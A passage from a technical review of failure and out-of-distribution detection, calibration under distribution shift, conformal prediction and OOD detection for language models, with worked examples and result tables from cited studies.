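Converting the logits to 64-bit numbers, or dividing them by a temperature, before applying the softmax fixes the fault. It had little effect on most of the convolutional networks, which were less confident. But any study that reports a new score beating MSP on a vision transformer may have compared it with an MSP baseline weakened by this fault. The maximum logit avoids the fault because it doesn't use the softmax.

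### Which errors count

In tests with new classes, the usual OOD test counts ID images that the classifier gets wrong as images to accept, while a test of failure detection would count them as errors to reject. Jaeger and colleagues removed them, so the result shows only how well a score separates images of new classes from correctly classified ID images. With a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, MSP ranked second of 12 scores by AUROC when the misclassified images were removed and seventh when they were counted as images to accept.

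Removing these images isolates the effect of new classes, but a deployed classifier encounters both kinds of error. The published AUROCs for the vision transformer make it possible to estimate how each score would handle the mixture:

| Errors to separate from right answers | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.903 | 0.830 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.919 | 0.943 |

The AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of these figures, weighted by the number of errors of each kind. The classifier makes about 756 errors on its 9,000 ID test images. Adding 10,000 new-class images gives an AUROC of 0.918 for MSP and 0.935 for Mahalanobis. Adding only 1,000 gives 0.912 for MSP and 0.894 for Mahalanobis. The two scores are equal at about 2,300 new-class images, or one input in five, so MSP is the better choice for this classifier unless new classes are more common than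 that.

A user also can't tell from a low AURC where to set the threshold. Jaeger and colleagues tested a procedure that chooses a threshold on validation images so that, with high probability, at most 15% of accepted answers are wrong. With ConfidNet's score on CIFAR-100, the guarantee held on ordinary test images but began to fail as corruption increased.

### How AUGRC corrects AURC

Two years later, three of the four researchers who created FD-Shifts helped replace its main metric, AURC. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) found that AURC gives too much weight to a few very confident errors.

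This happens because selective risk divides the number of errors by the number of accepted answers. An error at rank 1 is the only accepted answer at the first step and one of two at the second, so it raises the risk sharply at low coverage. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) expresses AURC as a weighted error rate. For large test sets, an error's weight is minus the logarithm of the share of answers ranked at or above it. Among 10,000 answers, an error at the top counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle.

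Traub and colleagues divide the number of accepted errors by all N inputs instead of by the number accepted. They call this the generalized risk, and the area under its curve AUGRC. In the example with five answers, the generalized risks are 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5. An error at the top now counts only twice as much as one in the middle. AUGRC is the share of all inputs that are accepted errors, averaged over every possible coverage, and for right and wrong answers it depends on just two quantities:

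AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)²

Here a is the accuracy, and the AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer ranks higher. In the example, a is 0.6 and the AUROC is 5/6, so AUGRC is (1/6) · 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.12. The area under the straight lines joining the five generalized risks, starting from zero, is also 0.12. Raising either the accuracy or the AUROC while the other stays the same always lowers AUGRC.

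AURC lacks this property. Traub and colleagues compared two systems on CIFAR-10, and the one with lower accuracy and worse AUROC had the lower (better) AURC. A handful of confident errors, out of 446 in total, had raised the other system's AURC. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the metric partly measured mistakes in the test set. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six datasets.

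The comparison of MSP with Mahalanobis still holds. With the published accuracies and AUROCs for CIFAR-100, the formula's values, again multiplied by 1,000, are about 11 for MSP and 17 for Mahalanobis on ordinary images, 49 and 88 on unseen sub-classes, and 170 and 164 on new classes from CIFAR-10.

Selective risk is still the right figure for someone who has already chosen a threshold. For example, a doctor who sees only accepted answers wants to know what fraction of those are wrong. The objection applies to averaging this risk over all thresholds.

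Neither metric distinguishes minor errors from serious ones if every error counts as 1. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with errors at the same ranks have the same AURC, however harmful the errors are, and that the system with the lower utility can have the better AURC. Suppose one error in the five-answer example is a harmless misspelling and the other is a missed tumour. The system is more dangerous if the missed tumour is at rank 3, but its AURC is 0.197 either way. AUGRC also accepts other measures of loss, so a user who knows how harmful each error is can include that information.

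### Newer scores and more distant shifts

FD-Shifts predates many current detectors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, revised in 2026, compared 22 scores using AURC and AUGRC. They trained classifiers on four sets of small images and sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training images in CLIP's features. For each case they report the group of scores that statistical tests could not distinguish from the best. These scores appeared most often:

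| Test | Convolutional network (VGG-13) | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on ID images | MSP, GEN, trained confidence scores | MSP, GEN |
| Near OOD | energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | no consistent leader |
| Middle OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

GEN, like MSP, uses only the predicted probabilities. CTM compares the direction of an input's feature vector with the directions of the class averages. fDBD measures distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, and NNGuide adjusts the energy score using nearby training examples. The residual and reconstruction scores measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the patterns common in the training data.

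Simple probability scores are still the best at catching errors on familiar images, as in the 2022 result. For new classes, scores based on the geometry of the features do better as the images become less like the training data. The study did not include corrupted images or unseen sub-classes, so it did not test the newer scores on the shifts where MSP had some of its clearest leads. It also compared OOD images only with correctly classified ID images, much as Jaeger and colleagues did.

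Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would suit a new classifier without any OOD data. Their predictor uses eight measurements of how tightly the training features cluster by class and how well the clusters align with the classifier's weights. They fitted it to VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks, where it selected about eight of the 22 scores. The AUGRC gap between the best selected score and the best of all 22 was 55–80% smaller than the gap from always using the strongest single score.

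This comparison favours the predictor, because a user who receives eight recommendations doesn't know which is best. Random lists of the same length did worse on the ResNet-18 networks, so the measurements carry information. But random lists did about as well on 47 ImageNet models and on vision transformers.

### Rejecting errors and unfamiliar inputs together

If MSP is best for errors on familiar classes and other scores are better for new classes, a system could use both. Li, Sha and colleagues proposed such a system in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (March 2026). It accepts an answer only if an OOD score and a confidence score each pass a separate threshold. They count a wrong answer on an ID image and any answer on an OOD image as errors, and define coverage as the share of ID images accepted.

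Many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage. Their metric, DS-AURC (DS for "double scoring"), takes the pair with the lowest risk at each level of coverage and then computes the area as before. These are results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, again multiplied by 1,000:

| Score | Near OOD, alone | Near OOD, with MSP | Far OOD, alone | Far OOD, with MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 203 | 202 | 368 | 368 |
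| Energy | 206 | 198 | 346 | 342 |
| ViM | 271 | 198 | 359 | 321 |
| GRAM | 536 | 201 | 549 | 313 |

GRAM is the worst score alone but the best one to combine with MSP on far OOD images. This fits Krumpl and colleagues' finding that GRAM misses errors on familiar images. On near OOD images, adding a second score hardly helps. The gain was larger with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, where adding the Mahalanobis score to MSP lowered the figure from 241 to 226 for near OOD and from 98 to 77 for far OOD.

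Part of this advantage comes from the metric. DS-AURC uses the test labels to choose the best pair of thresholds at every coverage, and a user doesn't have those labels. The choices include switching off the OOD threshold, which leaves only MSP, so adding a second score can never make DS-AURC worse.

Li, Sha and colleagues ran one test closer to real use. They chose thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set and then replaced it with MNIST digits. Their measure was F1 for accepting correct answers, multiplied by 100, so higher is better:

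| Thresholds | MSP alone | ReAct alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen with CIFAR-10 | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Best possible for MNIST | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

The system that combined two scores beat the better single score by 1.1 points, even though its thresholds came from the wrong OOD set. But those thresholds lowered its result by 5.9 points.

On near-OOD images, better training also helped more than a second score did. A new training recipe from the same paper raised the classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With MSP alone, the recipe lowered the near-OOD figure from 202 to 173 and the far-OOD figure from 368 to 314.

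In theory, the optimal rule adds the two risks and declines when P(error|x, ID) + k · r(x) exceeds c, the penalty for declining. Using a separate threshold for each score is less accurate. If c is 0.3 and both terms are 0.25, the total is 0.5, so the system should decline, but two thresholds of 0.3 would let it answer. Lowering both thresholds to 0.2 would make it decline, but it would then also decline an input with terms of 0.25 and 0, which it should answer.

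Selective classification methods that merge the scores into one number are closer to this rule. SIRC, which Guoxuan Xia and Christos-Savvas Bouganis introduced in 2022, starts from a softmax score and lowers it when a second score, computed from the features, suggests an unfamiliar input. On CIFAR-100, the version of SIRC that did best on near OOD had an AURC of 198 on near OOD and 350 on far OOD, slightly better than MSP. On ImageNet, every version of SIRC and two versions of the plug-in rule of Narasimhan and colleagues did slightly worse than MSP. The theory assumes that the system knows both risks, but these methods use rough substitutes for them.

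### Medical tests

The best score differs between medical benchmarks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a medical imaging study by Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger in which no score beat MSP across all sources of error. They also cite OpenMIBOOD, a benchmark for detecting OOD medical images, on which feature-based scores lead. The results may be compatible, because the first study is about catching the classifier's errors and OpenMIBOOD is about detecting OOD images.

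On the tissue samples in FD-Shifts, a vision transformer's accuracy fell from 99.6% for familiar hospitals to 83.4% for a new one. On the new hospital's images, the AURC was 62.5 for MSP, 61.0 for the maximum logit and 95.1 for Mahalanobis. With Monte Carlo dropout, a common way to estimate uncertainty, accuracy on these images was 60.5% and the AURC of the averaged MSP rose to 304.

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using the first 48 hours of data. They left certain groups out of training, such as newborns, patients with epilepsy or patients admitted for planned treatment, and tested whether the models were more uncertain about those patients. The models could reliably distinguish only newborns, whose records differed most from the rest.

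They also multiplied one measurement at a time by up to 10,000, as a data-entry error might. Most models became more confident, and the AUROC for separating altered from normal records fell well below 0.5. This is consistent with the proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks become confident far from their training data. Two simple models of the records, which did not predict deaths, detected these changes much better.

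Planned admissions are a covariate shift, so a model may still predict well for them. Ulmer and colleagues did not test whether uncertainty separated right predictions from wrong ones. High confidence in a prediction is much harder to defend when the record contains an impossible measurement.

AURC is also unstable on small medical datasets. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses only 917 images, and reports AURC separately for each part of the data because small samples can distort it. In a test on all 917 images, one wrong label on the most confident prediction would raise AUGRC by about 1 on the scale used above. It would raise AURC by about 8, which is more than the 7.2 gap between MSP and Mahalanobis on ordinary CIFAR-100 images.

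The Pap smear paper also points out that researchers who report AURC rarely check whether the confidences are numerically accurate. AURC and AUGRC, like AUROC, depend only on the order of the scores, so they can't measure that accuracy.

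## Calibration as images are progressively corrupted

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how the calibration of models' confidence changes as data move away from the training distribution. They altered ordinary test data in steps and recorded accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) at each step.

### Eighty corrupted versions of each test set

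For images, the researchers trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them under 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. A blurred photograph still belongs to the same class, so this is covariate shift. They also trained a network to predict whether someone would click on an online advertisement. The data had 37 million examples with 26 categorical features each, and the researchers replaced a growing share of these features with random values.

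They compared seven methods. The simplest reads confidence directly from the softmax, and another adjusts it by temperature scaling. Dropout averages predictions over many runs with randomly disabled units, and an ensemble averages those of ten separately trained networks. The other three are approximately Bayesian, two of them only in the last layer.

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax, as ODIN does in its first step. To make confidence accurate, developers take labelled in-distribution (ID) images that the network did not train on and pick the T whose probabilities best fit the labels. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives many answers with a gap of 4.4 between its logits. The softmax turns this gap into 98.8% confidence, but only 90% of the answers are right. Setting T = 2 reduces the gap to 2.2 and the confidence to 90%. The top class stays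 the same, so accuracy does not change.

These are ECEs in percentage points over all the shifted test sets. A quarter of those sets had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advertising, median | Advertising, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
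| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

On both image datasets, accuracy fell and ECE rose for every method as the corruption grew stronger. The methods had similarly low ECEs under weak corruption, but under strong corruption temperature scaling lost much of its benefit and the ensemble did best. The predictions of an ensemble's networks tend to differ on unfamiliar images, a sign of epistemic uncertainty, and averaging them lowers the confidence. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the gain. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so the ensemble's advantage does not come from size alone.

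This order did not hold on the advertising data, so it may not apply generally. Temperature scaling made ECE worse there, and the ensemble was no better calibrated than the plain network, although it ranked likely clicks better at most levels of shift.

For text, Ovadia and colleagues trained a network on posts from ten newsgroups and used posts from ten others as shifted data. Those posts belong to classes the network never saw, so any confidence in its answers is too high. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain about them. In a similar test with DNA from known and unknown bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

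### Newer networks and newer training methods

The 2019 networks were small by current standards, and some later ones stay much better calibrated on corrupted images. In *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023) applied 18 kinds of corruption from the same family and averaged ECE over clean images and all five strengths. On ImageNet, the average ECE was 10.5 points for a ResNet-152 and 3.8 for the vision transformer ViT-B. Temperature scaling raised the transformer's figure slightly, to 4.2.

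Pretraining on more data does not explain the difference. The transformer and a convolutional network called BiT-M were both pretrained on ImageNet-21K, yet BiT-M's ECE was 11.7. A ResNeXt pretrained on a huge collection of social media images had an ECE of 15.4.

Recent work has concentrated on training. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, noticed that networks are often best calibrated early in training, and that later training adds little accuracy but a lot of confidence. Their method, EUA-Cal, keeps a copy of the network from that early stage. It then retrains from scratch, with one penalty for moving too far from the copy's predictions and another based on how the copy's features cluster by class. For a ResNet-50, this cut ECE on clean images from 3.4 to 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and from 9.2 to 1.3 on CIFAR-100. On the corrupted versions of both datasets,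 it had lower ECE than most competing methods at every corruption strength.

Good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar data. When Xie and colleagues applied EUA-Cal to a language model fine-tuned on easy science questions, its ECE was 1.7 points on new questions of that kind and 12.5 points on common-sense questions.

The experiments also show that calibration can improve while detection gets worse. Four other calibration methods, published between 2022 and 2026, lowered the ECE of a classifier trained on TinyImageNet from 5.5 points to between 1.4 and 2.1, but the AUROC for telling TinyImageNet from CIFAR-10 fell from 0.850 to between 0.809 and 0.833. A developer who chose by AUROC between the original classifier and these four would have kept the original, which had the worst calibration of the five. EUA-Cal improved both calibration and detection,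 with an ECE of 1.4 and an AUROC of 0.865.

### When 90% confidence means 60% accuracy

Suppose a classifier gives many answers with 90% confidence. On in-distribution data, 90% of those answers are right, but after a shift only 60% are. Its confidence after the shift is therefore 30 percentage points too high.

This can happen even if the model treats every picture exactly as before. Say that these answers concern two kinds of picture, clear ones, on which 95% are right, and blurred ones, on which 45% are. If nine in ten ID pictures are clear, accuracy is

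0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.45 = 0.90.

If only three in ten are clear after the shift, it is

0.3 · 0.95 + 0.7 · 0.45 = 0.60.

The validation set contained the old mixture, so temperature scaling fitted the confidence to that mixture. With two classes, lowering the confidence from 90% to 60% would require a temperature 5.4 times as high. That value can't be estimated from the ID data, and it would make the same answers on ID pictures 30 points underconfident, so no single temperature is right for both ID and corrupted pictures.

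If a detector separates the old pictures from the new ones with an AUROC of 0.95 over a few hundred pictures, that is strong evidence that the data have changed. But the AUROC would be the same if the classifier were right on 90% of the new pictures or on 20%, so we can't get the 60% figure from it.

Labels from the new source would allow an estimate of the model's accuracy there. With 100 randomly chosen answers checked by hand, the estimate would usually fall within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy, and with 400 it would usually fall within 5. Without new labels, one could average the in-distribution (ID) accuracies for clear and blurred pictures, weighted by how common each kind is now. This requires knowing that blur is the change that matters and that accuracy on each kind has stayed the same.

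### Lowering confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliarity can still help if unfamiliar inputs tend to be the ones on which the model is overconfident. Tomani and colleagues' method, density-aware calibration, gives each input x its own temperature:

S(x) = w₀ + w₁s₁(x) + … + w_L s_L(x)

Here s_l(x) is the nearest-neighbour distance that Sun and colleagues used for detection, computed from the features in layer l. The method learns the weights from labelled ID images and does not allow negative weights on the distances, because a negative weight would raise confidence on outliers. A standard calibration method then adjusts the result.

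With one layer, w₀ = 1 and w₁ = 2, a familiar input at distance 0.2 gets a temperature of 1.4, and an unfamiliar one at distance 0.9 gets 2.8. If the model is choosing between two classes and the logit gap is 3.08 for both inputs, its confidences are 90% and 75%. If accuracy on such unfamiliar inputs is 60%, the higher temperature lowers confidence by only 15 of the 30 percentage points needed to match it.

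These are some of the average ECEs, in percentage points, over clean and corrupted images:

| Classifier | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling with density |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 34.4 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 23.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet, BiT-M | 11.7 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
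| ImageNet, ViT-B | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Tomani and colleagues combined density with five calibration methods on each of 12 classifiers. Adding density lowered the average ECE in 59 of the 60 cases, by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half. This is good evidence that distance from the training data carries information about overconfidence under these corruptions, even when the developer has never seen them. The useful distances came from hidden layers and never from the logits.

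But the weights come from ID images, so the size of the correction for an input far from those images is an extrapolation. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2024) adds that the method ignores the labels of the neighbours it finds. An input whose neighbours are half cats and half dogs gets the same temperature as one whose neighbours are all cats at the same distances.

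Distance-aware networks build the correction into the model. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) describes the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which first appeared in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). SNGP changes an ordinary network in two places.

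The first change is to the hidden layers, which may otherwise give a familiar and an unfamiliar input almost the same features. Many networks consist of blocks that add a correction g(x) to their input x. SNGP limits how much g can change when x changes. If g changes by at most a fraction α of the distance between two inputs, the block multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. With α = 0.1 and ten blocks, the final distance is between 0.35 and 2.6 times the original. In practice SNGP preserves distances only approximately, because real networks also compress their inputs into fewer dimensions and too tight a limit on g reduces accuracy.

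The second change replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty about the logits grows with distance from the training features. Averaging over this uncertainty brings the class probabilities closer together. In the default version, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the network rescales its logits by an amount that depends on this uncertainty, much like using a separate temperature for each input.

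Liu, Padhy and colleagues report that SNGP consistently beat other single-network methods on accuracy, calibration and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, in tests on images and language. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* says that SNGP's calibration and detection are about as good as an ensemble's and that it needs little more computing resources than one network, but notes that it cannot capture the disagreement between separately trained networks. The Gaussian-process last layer and the limits on the hidden layers both seem to matter, because Ovadia and colleagues had tried another kind of Gaussian process as a last layer without those limits, and it did no better than their other last-layer methods.

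The theoretical case for SNGP rests on a worst-case argument. Outside the training data, nature may choose any labels, including those that make the model's prediction as bad as possible. The safest prediction there gives every class the same probability. For an input that may come from either source, the best confidence is then

P(ID|x) · (confidence on ID data) + P(OOD|x) · (1 / number of classes).

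With ten classes, an ID confidence of 90% and even odds that the input is ID or OOD, this gives a confidence of 50%. If a perfect detector is certain that the input is OOD, the confidence drops to 10%. That suits new classes, but for the corrupted pictures, which the classifier still labels with 60% accuracy, it is 50 points too low, a larger error than the original overconfidence. Liu, Padhy and colleagues acknowledge that the uniform answer is conservative and that a different one can make sense when an unfamiliar class is related to a known one, such as a pickup truck for a classifier trained on trucks.

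### Prediction intervals and the density ratio

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee instead of a corrected confidence. Take a program that estimates people's ages from photographs. Its developers record the size of its errors on labelled photographs that it did not train on, and find the value that 90% of the errors do not exceed. If this is five years, the program reports its estimate plus or minus five years. As long as new photographs come from the same source, the interval contains the true age at least 90% of the time, however bad the program is. (Researchers call this share "coverage", but it has nothing to do with the coverage of selective classification.)

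A covariate shift breaks the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores it by weighting each recorded error by the likelihood ratio r(x), which is the density of its input in the new source divided by its density in the old one. This ratio is also the ideal score for OOD detection, but the weighting depends on its values, up to a constant factor, and not only on their order.

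Suppose errors are spread evenly between 0 and 5 years for clear photographs and between 0 and 20 years for blurred ones. One in ten of the old photographs is blurred, and seven in ten of the new ones are. The correct weights are 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 for clear photographs and 0.7/0.1 = 7 for blurred ones. With plenty of data, the results depend on the share of blurred photographs that the developers assume:

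| Assumed share of blurred photographs | Interval | New intervals that contain the true age |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no weighting) | ± 4.9 years | 46% |
| 40% (wrong ratio) | ± 15 years | 82.5% |
| 70% (correct ratio) | ± 17.1 years | 90% |

If the ratio is wrong, the theorem no longer guarantees at least 90% coverage on the new data, though the intervals may still do well in practice. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) likewise makes the correction conditional on knowing the ratio. The method also requires P(y|x) to stay the same, so it does not protect against new classes.

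Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, which they resampled to create a shift. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true density ratio raised the latter to 90.8%. When they instead estimated the ratio by training a classifier to tell old unlabelled inputs from new ones, the figure was 91.0%. Such a classifier is an OOD detector that has seen examples of the shift. The problem had only five input variables, and estimating a density ratio for images is much harder.

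The more clearly a detector can separate old inputs from new ones, the less useful this method is for estimating accuracy on the new ones. Weighting reduces the effective number of labelled examples to roughly (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each labelled input. Suppose old and new inputs follow two normal distributions of equal variance. If the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.70, then 1,000 labelled ID inputs have an effective sample size of about 580. At an AUROC of 0.95, it falls to about 4 or 5. If the old and new inputs don't overlap at all, the old labels provide no information about accuracy on the new ones.

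Even with the right ratio, the guarantee is an average over the sets of labelled examples the developers might have drawn, and their particular set may do worse. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies guarantees for the particular set drawn. In one example, the ratio is about 21 in one region and close to 1 elsewhere, and a bound based on the largest ratio treats the labelled set as if it were 21 times smaller.

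### Estimating accuracy without labels

Another line of research tries to estimate accuracy itself, such as the 60% in the example, from unlabelled shifted data. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. Three of the methods are simple to describe:

- Average thresholded confidence finds a threshold on labelled ID data and takes the share of new inputs above it as the estimated accuracy.
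- Difference of confidences measures how far average confidence falls between the ID data and the new data.
- Agreement measures how often different models give the same answer.

For each dataset, Yu and colleagues computed the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and called the method effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. The correlation measures how well a method ranks the models, but not how close its accuracy estimates are to the true values. For example, estimates of 90%, 80% and 70% for models with accuracies of 60%, 50% and 40% have a perfect rank correlation, although each is 30 points too high.

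| Test data | What changed | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | corruptions | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | corruptions, strongest level | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 4 |
| NICO++ | backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 9 |
| iWildCam | locations of wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | hospitals | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 2 |
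| CelebA | only blond men | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods work on synthetic corruptions but cannot handle the variety of real shifts. Their results only partly support this, since six of the ten methods failed on ImageNet-C, which is synthetic, and nine succeeded on NICO++, which uses real photographs. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easier because its shifts mostly change the inputs and leave their relation to the labels much the same. On the tissue images from new hospitals, by contrast, the models that agreed most with other models tended to be less accurate.

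The failure on CelebA probably comes from classifiers using sex as a clue to hair color. The task is to say whether a person in a photograph is blond, and most blond people in the training data are women, so the classifiers learn to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. A method that estimates accuracy from confidence counts many of these wrong answers as right.

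## Language models: unfamiliar prompts and stated confidence

The image classifiers in these experiments had a known training set and a fixed list of classes. Language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually lack both. Their training text is vast and developers often keep it secret, so outsiders can't check whether it contains anything like a given prompt. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as an obstacle to using OOD detection with large language models. The paper adds that these models train in several phases on different data, so it is unclear what "in-distribution" should mean.

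Researchers therefore choose a reference set and call a text OOD when it is unlike that set. For example, *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) uses ordinary text messages as the reference set and counts spam as OOD, although the model has probably read plenty of spam in training.

A classifier always mislabels an image of a new class because the correct label isn't on its list of classes. A language model has no such list and can in principle produce any answer, so it may still answer an unfamiliar prompt well. This is closer to covariate shift than to new-class shift, and the probability of error on an unfamiliar prompt, P(error|x, OOD), has to be measured by experiment.

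### A detector for summaries and translations

AP-OOD detects out-of-distribution inputs to models that turn one text into another, such as a cooking recipe given to a news summariser. The model's encoder represents each token of the input as a vector, called an embedding. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) averaged the embeddings over the whole text and measured the Mahalanobis distance between that average and the averages of the training texts.

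Averaging a text's token embeddings can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Suppose every text has two tokens, with embeddings near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in familiar texts and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in unfamiliar ones. Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance measure applied to the averages can separate them.

Hofmann and colleagues replace the plain average with a weighted one:

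1. Take a learned vector w and compute w · z for each token embedding z.
2. Convert these values into weights with a softmax, after multiplying them by a constant β, so that tokens that match w count more.
3. Take the weighted average of the values w · z.
4. Do the same for the tokens of all the training texts together, and square the difference between the two averages.
5. Repeat with other learned vectors and add up the squares. A large total means an unfamiliar text.

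In the example, let w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The familiar text has values of 2 and −2 with weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so its weighted average is 1.93. The unfamiliar text has two values of 0, so its average is 0, and the detector can now distinguish the two texts. With β = 0, all tokens count equally, and the method can reproduce the Mahalanobis distance if it uses as many vectors as the embedding has dimensions.

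The vectors come from training on ID texts alone. Training makes the squared differences small for those texts, and an extra term rewards longer vectors because w = 0 would make every difference zero. Developers who have examples of other text can add them as outliers, which improved detection in the tests.

For summarisation, Hofmann and colleagues used PEGASUS, a model fine-tuned on BBC news articles. These are AUROCs for separating BBC articles from four other kinds of text:

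| OOD texts | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News from CNN and the *Daily Mail* | 0.690 | 0.975 | 0.417 |
| News from 38 publications | 0.864 | 0.985 | 0.529 |
| Reddit posts | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.826 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.779 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the model's own summary is, token by token, according to the model. It ranked the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles as slightly more familiar than the BBC's. A known failure of such models may contribute to this. Given a CNN article, a summariser trained on the BBC may write only "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that can be very probable according to the model even though it is useless as a summary.

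AP-OOD's average FPR@95 was 4.7%, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method. But in this test, a method should flag every CNN article, even if the model summarised it well.

OOD texts were much harder to detect in English-to-French translation. The OOD sets were texts about computing, law and medicine, the Koran, film subtitles, and three sets of news and news discussions from the same WMT collection as the training data. AP-OOD again had the lowest average FPR@95, but it was 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for perplexity. With output embeddings, its AUROC ranged from 0.57 on legal texts to 0.94 on computing texts.

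All of these sentences have correct French translations, and a user may not want a warning about news from the training collection. A detector's failure to separate such sets may therefore not matter to users.

Perplexity was competitive on translation but poor on summaries. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to an article having more good summaries than a sentence has good translations. The model spreads its probability among the possible summaries even when the article is familiar. Logit-based scores have the same weakness with photographs that fit several labels.

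### Useful features that rank texts backward

Saghir's experiments show two ways a text detector can mislead. First, it can look excellent because spam messages differ in length from other messages. One detector separated ordinary text messages from spam with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length, with equal numbers of each kind in every length group. For jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, the AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.455. Other scores held up or improved, and the matched test kept only about 30% of the messages in the spam data.

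Even after length matching, a distance score can rank texts in the wrong order. Saghir described each text by nine features of how a model's internal representation changes from layer to layer, and scored it by its Mahalanobis distance from the reference texts. On hate speech, with ordinary tweets as the reference, the AUROC was 0.444, so the detector more often rated the ordinary tweet as the more unusual one. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine features, so the features did contain information that distinguishes hate speech from ordinary tweets.

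This happens because the hateful tweets cluster tightly. A group's average squared distance from the reference centre is the squared distance of the group's own centre plus the group's spread around that centre. Suppose the nine features are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1 in the reference texts, so that the texts' average squared distance is 9. If an OOD group is shifted by 1 in a single feature but has a variance of only 0.7 in each, its average is 1 + 9 · 0.7 = 7.3. Its members are therefore closer on average than the reference texts, even though its centre is farther away. Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar effect with images of house numbers, which lie inside the wider distribution of CIFAR-10.

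To test the explanation, Saghir rescaled each OOD group around its own centre until its spread matched that of the ordinary texts. Stretching the hate speech group raised its AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545. Spam was more spread out than ordinary messages, so Saghir shrank that group, and its AUROC fell from 0.742 to 0.636. The adjustment helps diagnose the problem but can't fix it, because it requires knowing which texts are OOD.

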